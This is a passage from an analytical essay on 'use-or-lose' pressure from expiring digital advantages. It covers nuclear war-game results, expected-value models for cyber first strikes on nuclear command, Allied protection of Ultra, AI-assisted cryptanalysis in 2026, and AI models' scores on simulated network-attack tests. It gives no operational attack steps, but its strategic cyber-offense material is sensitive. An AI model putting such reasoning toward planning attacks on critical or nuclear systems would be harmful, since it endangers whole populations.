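More than half of the exploit-only teams left the exploit unused in the first scenario, although they knew it might not last. Many wanted to save it, and some feared nuclear retaliation. Once the neighbor had invaded, nearly all the teams with an exploit used it. Healey and Jervis's escalation inversion predicts this jump, but it would also occur if teams simply used the exploit once the stakes were high enough. The exploit was so attractive that just over 30 percent of the teams without one still included one in their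 plans for the second scenario.

Being vulnerable did not make teams strike first with nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams were vulnerable and had no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that the vulnerability made them more restrained, and some doubted that their own weapons would launch. This is evidence against the fear that a state would launch an early nuclear strike if its command system were threatened. But some teams tried to protect themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch the weapons. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor successfully attacked its command system, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. Using the exploit against such a team to prevent a nuclear war could start one.

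The exploit also made teams bolder in other ways. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use only the exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned to use only other attacks. Players most often said they used the exploit to limit the neighbor's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought hacking was less likely to cause escalation than other options. Schneider and colleagues mention the limited life of exploits as another reason players found this one too valuable to leave unused.

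The game can't show how much an exploit's limited life mattered, because every team with an exploit received the same warning. In a better test, researchers would tell some teams that their exploit would fail the next day and others that it would last for years. The nuclear results also depend on very few teams, since 21 percent is roughly six teams and 11 percent is three if the groups were about equal in size.

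Nobody played the neighbor, so teams never faced an opponent reacting to their moves, and Schelling's spiral of mutual fear could not develop. The players included students as well as officials, only about 15 percent called themselves experts on hacking, and none of them risked dying in a nuclear war. These differences may partly explain why they were less cautious than the officials in the earlier games, but the game's design probably matters more. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. If players had ignored it, the researchers could have concluded that weaker exploits would matter even less.

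They think a single exploit could disable a country's nuclear command only if the system were highly centralized and had few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that centralized command hubs, which make a network more efficient, can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. If the network were more dispersed, an attacker would have to doubt that one exploit could stop every launch, and would have less reason to risk using it before it expired.

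## Whether a digital first strike could be worth a war

Unlike players in a war game, a real government could get people killed by using an exploit before it expires. It would have to decide whether its digital advantage was worth a war that might otherwise never happen. The simple formula and numbers below only illustrate what it would have to believe to strike first, and don't come from the scholarly literature.

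### How likely war would have to be

Suppose a country would lose 120 units in a war fought without its digital advantage, and 100 units in a war fought with it. Let K be the 100 units and E the 20 units of loss that the advantage prevents. Let w be the chance that war comes even if the government holds back, and d the chance that the advantage has gone by then.

By attacking now, the government makes sure that it fights with the advantage. This helps only if war was coming anyway and the advantage would have disappeared first, so the average gain is w·d·E. But the attack may start a war that would never have happened, and the average loss from that is (1 − w)·K. Attacking early therefore pays only if:

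w·d·E > (1 − w)·K

With K at 100, the government should attack only if it puts the chance of war above these levels:

| What the advantage saves in a war | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 20 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| E = 100 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| E = 500 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

If the advantage saves 20 units and has an even chance of disappearing, the government would have to be more than 91 percent sure of war. If the advantage is almost certain to disappear, the government would still have to be 85 percent sure. The figure falls to about 53 percent only when the advantage halves the cost of the war.

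Doubling d has the same effect as doubling E, but d can't rise above 1. Even if a 20-unit advantage were certain to vanish, attacking early would be worthwhile only if the chance of war were above 83 percent. E has no such limit, so the size of the advantage and the belief that war is coming matter more than the speed of decay. Still, slow decay can remove almost all the pressure to attack early. At RAND's failure rate of about 1 percent in four weeks, even the 500-unit advantage justifies an attack only if the chance of war is at least 95 percent.

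Governments are seldom this sure that war is coming. President Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that during the Cuban missile crisis he had put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even. That range is below every figure in the table's first two rows, and the crisis ended without war.

If a government has already decided to fight, w is 1 and the expected loss is zero. As soon as its other forces are ready, it should therefore use any advantage that might decay. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* predicts much the same.

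The formula assumes that the attack starts a war. A limited digital attack may not start one, as the American operation against Iran in June 2019 showed. But without a war, the attacker doesn't gain E, which is what the advantage saves in a war, and it may have used up the exploit.

### What fear of the other side adds

The government may also worry that the rival will attack first. Let r be the chance that the rival would strike first if war came, and L the extra damage that an early attack would prevent. Attacking now pays if:

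w·(d·E + r·L) > (1 − w)·K

For the 20-unit advantage with an even chance of disappearing, setting r to 0.5 and L to 100 lowers the minimum chance of war that justifies an attack from 91 percent to about 63 percent. Fear of the rival lowers this threshold far more than decay could. The added term doesn't contain d, so the government would feel this pressure even if its exploit lasted forever.

If the rival makes the same calculation, each side has a reason to raise its estimate of w. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear. But L includes only damage that the early attack would prevent. Blinding a rival's radars for six hours doesn't destroy its missiles, and the rival may fire them in response.

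### What happens after the first blow

The British historian Lawrence Freedman thinks strategists have long exaggerated what a first blow can achieve. In a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *The Future of War* (2017), he points out that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor both achieved surprise in 1941, but both attackers were completely defeated. Countries recover, he argues, and an attacker that beats an army still has to deal with the society behind it. In 1870, the Prussians defeated the French at Sedan in a single day and captured their emperor, but the French fought on.

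Freedman applied the same reasoning to hacking in a lecture the following year. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *War strategist*, he told officers to ask "And then what?" when they imagine a cyberattack that turns off the lights. They would need to know how the victim would react, what the third and fourth blows would be, and whether they could win without taking territory.

Freedman's two examples from 1941 make first strikes look worse than they sometimes are, because both attackers took on stronger opponents. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a morning and won the war within six days. A brief digital effect could likewise be very valuable if other forces can finish their work before the victim recovers. But according to a summary of another Freedman essay in Parameters, the US Army War College's journal, surprises in the middle or at the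 end of a campaign sometimes prove the most decisive, which supports Libicki's case for keeping a reserve.

An attacker might strike without a plan to win a long war. War on the Rocks describes an attacker that hopes to land a disabling blow and win quickly, leaving Washington to decide whether to escalate. China, for example, would not need to defeat the United States if it could take Taiwan quickly and the United States accepted the result. Japan also hoped in 1941 that the United States would settle for a compromise, but the United States fought until Japan surrendered.

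The decision to attack depends on the value that leaders expect, and they can be badly wrong. According to another article on War on the Rocks, attackers often believe they can deliver a knockout blow if they act within a window of opportunity. Germany expected to destroy the Soviet army within months because Stalin had purged its officers. In 2018 Freedman said he didn't think Vladimir Putin was prepared to invade Ukraine, partly because invasions are difficult. He was right about the difficulty, but Putin invaded anyway in 2022.

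### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, gives a more technical reason to expect E to be small. He compares hacking to older forms of subversion, in which spies secretly work their way into an opponent's institutions. Hackers have to stay hidden while they learn to manipulate a system that somebody else built and runs. This limits three things:

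- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation to its effect.
- **Intensity** depends on how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches.
- **Control** is the attacker's hold over the system and over the effects.

An attacker that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 controlled the attack well, but they needed many months to prepare a blackout that lasted several hours. NotPetya did enormous damage, but much of it was to companies that Russia had no obvious reason to attack. Maschmeyer studied five major Russian operations in Ukraine, and Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* concludes that the strategic value of hacking will be modest. He published the study before the full-scale invasion, so it is better evidence about hacking as a substitute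 for war than about hacking that helps an army invade.

In a later article, Maschmeyer (2022) adds that digital operations tend to become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is, and in a crisis it is both. Healey (2022) objects that this assessment ignores several key factors. An article on War on the Rocks accepts that US Cyber Command is slow but attributes this to an organization inherited from the NSA's patient intelligence culture. It argues that operations that could help within hours take weeks or months, though the technology doesn't require the delay. If so, a military could reduce the delay by training and organizing its hackers differently.

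A government planning a first strike can also give up speed for more intensity and control. But long preparation gives the enemy more time to discover the intruders, so the attacks with the largest E may also have a high d. In the table, an early attack becomes worthwhile at the lowest chance of war when E and d are both high.

### Attacking a rival's nuclear command

E could be largest in an attack on a rival's nuclear command system, the sensors, command posts and communication links that leaders need to detect an attack and order a launch. Suppose a nuclear war would do 600 units of damage, but only 100 if a digital attack prevented most of the retaliation. Then E is 500, and if the attacker expects to lose the advantage soon (d = 0.9), striking is the better choice once the chance of war exceeds 18 percent. Kennedy's 1962 estimate of the chance of war was well above that.

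This result depends on the attack working. If it has a 20 percent chance of failing, and failure means the full 600 units, the required chance of war doubles to about 36 percent. With a 50 percent chance of failure, it rises to 61 percent.

There are good reasons to expect a digital first strike to fail. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, thinks a digital attack on nuclear command could at best act as a "pause button", because the target would find other ways to launch its weapons, perhaps without electronics. Nuclear states probably have several overlapping systems, and an attack would affect some for longer than others. The attacker also can't test its method on the real system without risking discovery. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, stresses that it would be hard to enter such a system remotely and control it unnoticed.

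*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) finds that the difficulty of an effective digital first strike varies across the parts of a nuclear system. Modern states have so many different warning sensors that disabling a few would achieve little. Command posts are scarce and have few links to the rest of the network, so losing one could do much more harm, but they would be the hardest part to enter. A hidden flaw in a component that many weapons share might give an attacker enough confidence to strike first, but planting one would take years of work in the supply chain.

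A government might still overestimate its chances. In the nuclear war games that Schneider and colleagues ran, overconfidence in exploits encouraged more aggressive plans against a neighboring country's nuclear forces.

### A secret advantage that can't be used as a threat

An attack that works perfectly and stays secret could be the most dangerous kind. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) starts from the fact that exploits, unlike nuclear weapons, usually have to stay secret to keep working. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because American officers could do little to stop them even after seeing them. This openness helped each side judge how much it would lose in a war.

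If the United States secretly disabled North Korea's ability to launch nuclear weapons, American leaders would see no need to back down in a crisis. North Korean leaders would think their weapons still worked, so they wouldn't back down either. The United States could correct that belief by revealing the attack, but North Korean technicians would then try to repair the system. Each side might push the crisis further than it would if both knew the truth.

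Gartzke and Lindsay set out what could happen in such a crisis:

| What the target finds | No attacker is inside | An attacker is inside |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | Stable deterrence | Greater risk of war |
| An intrusion it can't fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may rush to strike | The rival can briefly coerce, or the target may rush to strike |
| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

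If the target can't quickly repair the damage, the attacker may be able to reveal it and demand concessions. But the target can withdraw those concessions once its system works again, so the attacker has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts. The secret American program CANOPY WING would also have given only a temporary advantage. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to give false orders with computer-simulated voices, but the Soviets would eventually have restored their communications and learned how the Americans had disrupted them. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the United States would have had only one chance to use the program, probably together with a massive strike on Soviet forces.

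Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when one state is much better at hacking than the other, as with the United States and North Korea. The weaker state is less likely to notice an intrusion, and its small arsenal makes a disarming strike look more feasible. They still call the overall risk minuscule and think hacking raises it only slightly. They also note that a target that discovers an intrusion might realize it is weaker than it thought and compromise.

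### How a target could mistake spying for a disarming attack

Acton worries more about what the target finds, or thinks it has found. In his account, the pressure to act early falls on the target, which may fear losing its nuclear weapons, while the owner of the exploit may be in no hurry and may not want to attack.

He describes three ways in which a nuclear state could wrongly conclude that an opponent was trying to disarm it.

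**China could mistake spying for an attack.** The United States might enter China's nuclear networks only to check whether China was preparing to launch. If Chinese technicians found the intruders, they might not be able to work out what the code could do before their leaders had to decide how to respond. Even proof that the Americans were only spying would not reassure China much, because the stolen data could reveal where its mobile missiles were.

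**Malware aimed at a system for conventional war could accidentally spread to one that also supports nuclear forces.** The risk is greatest where the same satellites or communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton notes that every nuclear state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons.

A country that finds hackers in its military networks could blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that hackers had entered American military networks. They assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from the United States, Israel and Canada. Several countries have a reason to enter American nuclear networks, so a similar mistake could happen in a crisis with a nuclear power.

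A frightened government that believes its opponent can hack without leaving traces may blame the failure of a worn-out component on sabotage, even if no intrusion occurred.

Acton doesn't expect most targets to respond with an all-out nuclear strike. He thinks a government that feared being disarmed would be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down. It might also issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which could increase the chance of nuclear use later. The United States is less worried about losing its whole arsenal, but it might read an attack on its warning systems as preparation for a nuclear strike.

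Schneider is skeptical of much of this literature because it relies on guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. She notes that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. She thinks the more likely danger is that false data makes operators distrust their whole system. If nuclear forces were already on high alert, the confusion could lead to an accidental launch. North Korea may be less forgiving than most states, since its 2022 nuclear law allows preemptive use if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

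### Preparations inside American and Chinese networks

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines how a target's fears might affect a crisis between the United States and China. Serious digital attacks take a long time to prepare, so a government that wants the option in a war has to break into its target's systems during peacetime, even if it has no plans to attack.

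Defenders who find the intruders during a crisis face the problem in Acton's first case, and an intruder that only wanted information would struggle to prove it. The discovery could lead the defending government to raise both w and r in the formula, making its own early attack look more attractive.

Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways a government might respond to an intrusion. It might use force because it sees the intrusion as a serious threat, or because the intrusion adds to its other reasons for fighting. It might hold back because it decides the threat is a bluff, or because it takes the threat seriously but doesn't think it is worth a war.

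The evidence does not show which response is most likely, because the two countries had not faced a military crisis since developing these capabilities in the mid-2000s. Buchanan and Cunningham found that official US policy recognized the danger of mistaking spying for preparation for an attack, although recent changes in American strategy might have increased it. Chinese writers recognized that the two are hard to tell apart but did not discuss how this could lead to war. As of 2020, the countries also had no crisis hotline specifically for digital incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk "cannot be dismissed" but acknowledge that their evidence could also support the view that hacking adds no such risk.

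### Keeping nuclear command off limits

Governments can reduce some of these risks on their own. In Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, George Perkovich and Ariel Levite draw on a four-year project with Chinese researchers. They want senior political leaders to supervise any operation that enters highly sensitive systems, and to assume that the other side will eventually discover it. They also recommend independent risk reviews, because the hackers who propose an operation may not understand how it would look to a rival's nuclear commanders.

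Acton goes further and suggests that states agree not to hack each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors couldn't verify such a promise in the usual way, but each state would be searching its own networks, so a state that broke the promise would risk discovery and a response in kind. As evidence that such promises can work, Acton cites the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced hacking for commercial gain. In 2018 a US counterintelligence agency reported less Chinese activity than before the agreement, but that November a senior NSA official accused China of breaking it.

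Gartzke and Lindsay are doubtful about a ban because hacking depends on deception, and because the United States would still want a way to limit the damage if deterrence failed. A ban that relies on discovering intrusions is also least effective against a hacker who expects to stay hidden. In their analysis, an undiscovered intrusion raises the risk of war the most.

The states would also have to agree on which systems the ban covered. If a satellite carries both conventional and nuclear messages, protecting it means giving up a target that could matter a great deal in a conventional war. Acton suggests a smaller first step, in which governments assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve an operation against such systems.

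A state can also make its own command system harder to disable, which helps even if a rival breaks its promises. Schneider thinks the safest approach is to build several overlapping command posts and data centers, but this is also the most expensive. Acton suggests that armed forces consider not tracking their own mobile missiles once the missiles have dispersed, so that a hacker can't steal the locations. American missile submarines already work this way, since only the crew knows where a submarine is on patrol. Gartzke and Lindsay add that a state has to let its rivals know it has backups, because a rival that doesn't know about them may still expect its exploit to work.

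## Intelligence advantages that are lost when acted on

A state that has broken a rival's cipher can read the rival's messages for years, because reading them changes nothing the rival could notice. The state risks losing this access when it does something it could only have done by reading the messages. In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read intercepted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. Soviet diplomats switched to one-time pads, an encryption method that is unbreakable when used correctly, and British codebreakers lost most of their access to Soviet diplomatic traffic.

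Axelrod and Iliev's model counts both spying and attacking as "use," but codebreaking shows why it helps to separate collecting intelligence from acting on it. Reading decoded messages barely lowers the chance that the source survives the year, so the owner should read them regardless of the stakes. Acting openly on what they reveal can cause the owner to lose the source at once.

Suppose a year of reading is worth 1, the source has a 95 percent chance of lasting each year, and w is 0.9. The source is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. An action certain to reveal it reduces that value by 0.9 × 0.95 × 6.9, or about 5.9 years of reading. If a good cover story gives the source an 85 percent chance of lasting the year despite the action, the loss falls to about 0.6. A government can therefore justify giving up a good deal of an action's immediate benefit for a cover story.

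### How the Allies disguised Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the enemy's most secret ciphers in the Second World War, especially those German forces produced with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. German operators usually changed the machine's settings every day, so the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to keep working out new ones. A modest improvement in German procedure could have stopped them from reading the messages for months.

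Special liaison units carried the decrypted messages to a small number of senior officers, who could not keep copies. The officers were not supposed to act on a message unless the enemy could explain the action some other way. In the Mediterranean, decrypts gave the routes and sailing dates of convoys supplying German and Italian troops in North Africa. Before attacking a convoy, the British usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly where the convoy's crews would see it. According to one often-repeated story, after the British sank a convoy that no aircraft had spotted, London used a cipher the Germans could read to radio congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples.

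These precautions delay action and leave some targets alone. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew where to find a group of German supply ships in the Atlantic, and it decided to spare two of them so that the losses would look less suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance. The German navy investigated and concluded that Enigma was still secure. Early in the war, British officials also passed off decrypts as reports from a spy called Boniface, and some officers took the reports less seriously because they distrusted spies.

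Historians disagree about how much the need to keep Ultra secret hurt the defense of Crete in May 1941. General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defense, had decrypts of the German plan to land by air. His son later claimed that the rules on Ultra stopped Freyberg from moving troops to protect Maleme airfield, whose capture decided the battle. Antony Beevor and others think Freyberg misread a decrypt and expected a larger attack from the sea. Decrypts about a coming raid in November 1940 had not clearly identified Coventry as the target, so the best-known story about protecting Ultra, that Churchill let German bombers destroy the city to keep the secret, is false.

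When allies share an intelligence source, any of them can expose it by acting on it. In 1943 the US Navy wanted to use decrypts to hunt the submarine tankers that refueled other U-boats in remote parts of the Atlantic. The Admiralty worried that Germany would wonder how the Allies kept finding them. The Americans went ahead, and Allied forces sank seven of Germany's ten purpose-built tankers between May and October. German commanders grew suspicious again, but mostly blamed radar and spies.

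Germany did unknowingly shut out the codebreakers for most of 1942. On February 1, U-boats in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages regularly again until December. Meanwhile, Germany was reading the Allies' convoy cipher. The Allies learned this from Ultra and replaced the cipher in June 1943. Even an order to one's own ships can therefore reveal a source if the rival is also breaking codes.

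The Allies risked revealing that they had broken a code when enough was at stake. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers learned from messages in Japan's main naval code that a Japanese fleet would attack Midway. Delays in distributing new code books kept Japan from replacing the old ones until late May, when the US Navy already knew the plan. The Navy sank four Japanese carriers in June.

### AI and codebreaking in the autumn of 2026

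RSA, an older encryption method still in wide use, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Longer keys make this harder. In September 2026, people using AI agents set two factoring records in 16 days. An Anthropic researcher set the second by using Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary computers.

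In early November, Google DeepMind reported that its agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge digital signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. An attacker could use these methods mainly against old equipment whose owner never moved to longer keys.

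Anthropic's November 30 results concern post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of Anthropic's four papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack these standards, and the other three support the security of lattice encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

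The fullest outside assessment is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as n^(c·log n). That is much slower than the exponential growth designers had hoped for. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which increases c. With logarithms to base 2, 256^(log 256) is only 2⁶⁴, so c and factors that the formula leaves out account for most of the steps. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

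CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. If c alone determined the number of steps, it would have to be above 15 today, and lowering it to 2 would reduce the attack to 2¹²⁸ steps. The panel advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise told organizations to keep to its existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). NIST, the US agency that sets the standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them (NIST, 2026).

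Other discoveries, still unpublished, matter more to today's codebreakers. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a day later that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

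*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several outsiders' guesses about the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, noticed which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the attack might run on ordinary computers and break the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers may call a method broken even when attacking it is still impractical. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings.

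### Why a warning starts a clock

If a foreign agency had secretly found the same weakness, it would have learned from the December warning that its targets were about to change their encryption. Independent discovery is quite possible. Ferris (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* that both companies say they found the flaws independently. Their models and methods may be similar, though, so this is weaker evidence that a foreign agency would find the same thing. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness and kept quiet to exploit it. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

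A warning can also help others discover the secret. The NSA's guidance does not say that the algorithms it lists are broken, but a rival agency can draw the same inferences as Valsorda and use its own AI to search the most likely candidates for flaws.

The time a holder has left depends on the target. Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves after the warning. Governments are moving more slowly. An order that President Trump signed in June gives high-value US systems until 2030 to switch to post-quantum key agreement and until 2031 to switch signatures. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that agencies have until 2035 to finish. The NSA has warned that systems bought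 without the new protections could need costly hardware replacement, a particular problem for satellites and weapons that stay in service for decades.

As a source nears its end, its holder has less reason to protect it. If the source's chance of lasting another year falls from 95 percent to 50 percent, an action that openly reveals it in the earlier example sacrifices 0.8 years of reading instead of 5.9. The holder might then arrest spies it had only been watching, or publish an embarrassing message. It would still have little reason to start a war over a switch that takes years.

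Losing the source could also make a crisis worse. A government that reads its rival's orders can sometimes see that no attack is coming, which eases the mutual fear Schelling described. When the messages become unreadable, it loses that reassurance and may wonder why the rival changed its ciphers just then. On December 1, 1941, the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs for the second time in a month. American analysts took this as a sign of coming operations, but they had already lost track of the carriers heading for Pearl Harbor.

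The United States is also trying to limit who finds such weaknesses. Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on codebreaking at the NSA's request, and that the agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings. The rule would give defenders time to prepare before a flaw became public. But the NSA is also the country's main eavesdropping agency, and foreign governments would probably assume that it was using the flaw while few others knew of it. The pauses do not bind Chinese laboratories. If their models trail American ones by about seven months, as IAPS estimated earlier in the year, they could make similar discoveries by mid-2027.

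### Recorded messages and forged signatures

New encryption protects only the messages people send after adopting it. An eavesdropper that recorded an older conversation also recorded the public values the two sides used to agree on a secret key. If it later solves the mathematical problem behind those values, it can read the recording. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic for this purpose. Systems commonly combine ML-KEM, a newer method, with an older one, and the eavesdropper would then have to break both.

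The American project later called Venona shows how long such recordings can stay useful. It began in 1943 with Soviet telegrams that the US Army had collected. Soviet clerks had reused some one-time pads, which allowed American codebreakers to read the first passages in 1946. The codebreakers kept working on the telegrams until 1980. The results helped expose Klaus Fuchs, who had given atomic secrets to Moscow. Soviet intelligence learned of the project from its own agents by about 1949, but it could not take back messages that the Americans already had.

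After a warning, a holder that wants to read messages therefore urgently needs to record as many as possible, and can decrypt them later. This is a kind of use-or-lose pressure, but it leads to more eavesdropping, which the target may never notice.

A state that can forge a software company's signature, by contrast, can disguise hostile code as a genuine update only until the target's systems stop accepting the old signature method. Flame, a spying program that researchers exposed in May 2012, used a previously unknown variant of a cryptographic attack to pass itself off as Microsoft software. Microsoft blocked the forged certificates within about a week. A deadline for changing signatures therefore creates more pressure to attack early than a deadline for changing encryption does, although, as with expiring exploits, a state might hurry only to spy.

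### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

The location of a mobile nuclear weapon loses its value much faster than a decrypted message. A missile truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometers after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, though roads and terrain usually narrow that down. A submarine moving at a quiet 9 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area larger than Greece after a day. A country that wants to target these weapons has to keep finding them, and AI might help.

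Software can search recordings from underwater microphones for a submarine's faint engine sounds among the noise of whales and merchant ships. It can then combine these sounds with other sensor data to predict where the submarine will go next. To find mobile missiles, it can compare satellite radar images, which can be taken at night and through clouds, and direct a drone to anything that looks like a launcher. As with reading an enemy's coded messages, a military can keep this tracking secret while it only watches, but sinking a submarine reveals that it can find them.

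Some analysts expect a great deal from these methods. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Researchers at the Australian National University concluded in 2020 that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese simulation in which a submarine hunted by an AI system had only about a 5 percent chance of escape, even when it used decoys. A simulation is weak evidence of how such a system would perform in a real ocean against a crew using tactics its designers had not anticipated.

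Attempts to destroy mobile missile launchers have had mixed results. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers but had no confirmed kills of mobile ones. In June 2025, Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in less than two weeks. Israel had far better sensors than the coalition and controlled the air over western Iran. Iran still kept firing until the ceasefire, and destroying half of an enemy's launchers would be far from enough if they carried nuclear missiles.

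The hunted side can adapt quickly in some ways. It can deploy decoys, jam radar satellites, hide trucks in tunnels, or keep submarines in home waters that its own ships and aircraft protect. Building quieter submarines, as the Soviet Union did, takes years. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist expects AI to help the hiding side too, because AI can devise deceptions that confuse an enemy's sensors.

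### Whether a brief view would tempt its owner

A government that could suddenly see all of a rival's nuclear forces would have a very large advantage and good reason to expect it to disappear. In the illustration used for attacks on nuclear command, a disarming strike that was certain to succeed now but likely to be impossible later became worthwhile once the chance of war passed 18 percent. Suppose instead that the rival has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. If any surviving submarine would do the full 600 units of damage, the strike becomes worthwhile only once the chance of war passes about 47 percent. If the chance of destroying each submarine is 80 percent, that threshold rises to about 87 percent.

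A leader would also have to trust a system that nobody could test against the real target. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubt that AI will end mutual deterrence, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, and the defender would keep adapting. History gives their view some support, since the United States never attacked in the years when it could track Soviet missile submarines well. However, the Soviet Union also had land-based missiles, so sinking its submarines would not have disarmed it. A country with a few dozen launchers and no reliable submarines, such as North Korea, has more reason to fear a disarming strike.

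The more convincing worry, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani share, is that the hunted side might act out of fear. A government can't easily tell how well a rival can see its forces, so it may react to a breakthrough that doesn't exist. It could build more weapons, let local commanders launch if they lose contact, or plan to fire as soon as its radars detect an attack. The last two measures would make a false alarm much more dangerous. If the rival's ability to find its forces became known only during a crisis, the government would have to choose among these measures in a hurry.

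Dispersing missile trucks from their bases is the safest quick response, but in satellite images it can look like preparation for a launch. Russia sends some of its mobile missiles on patrol in peacetime, so a few trucks leaving their garrison need not alarm anyone. China has traditionally kept most of its launchers in garrison, so the United States would find a sudden departure there harder to interpret.

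## Short leads in AI and the temptation to use them

Breaking a cipher or learning to track submarines gives a state one kind of advantage, but having AI well ahead of everyone else's might give it several at once, because the same models can look for software flaws, attack encryption and search satellite images. The state would start to lose all of these advantages together once a rival's models caught up, which in 2026 usually took about half a year.

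### How quickly rivals catch up

The lag behind the leading AI models is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best ones come from Chinese companies, so they also give a rough idea of how far China trails the United States. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, four to seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

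The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

The comparison doesn't show how soon open models will match the jump in ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026), the American half of the team, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, the best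 American models took full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

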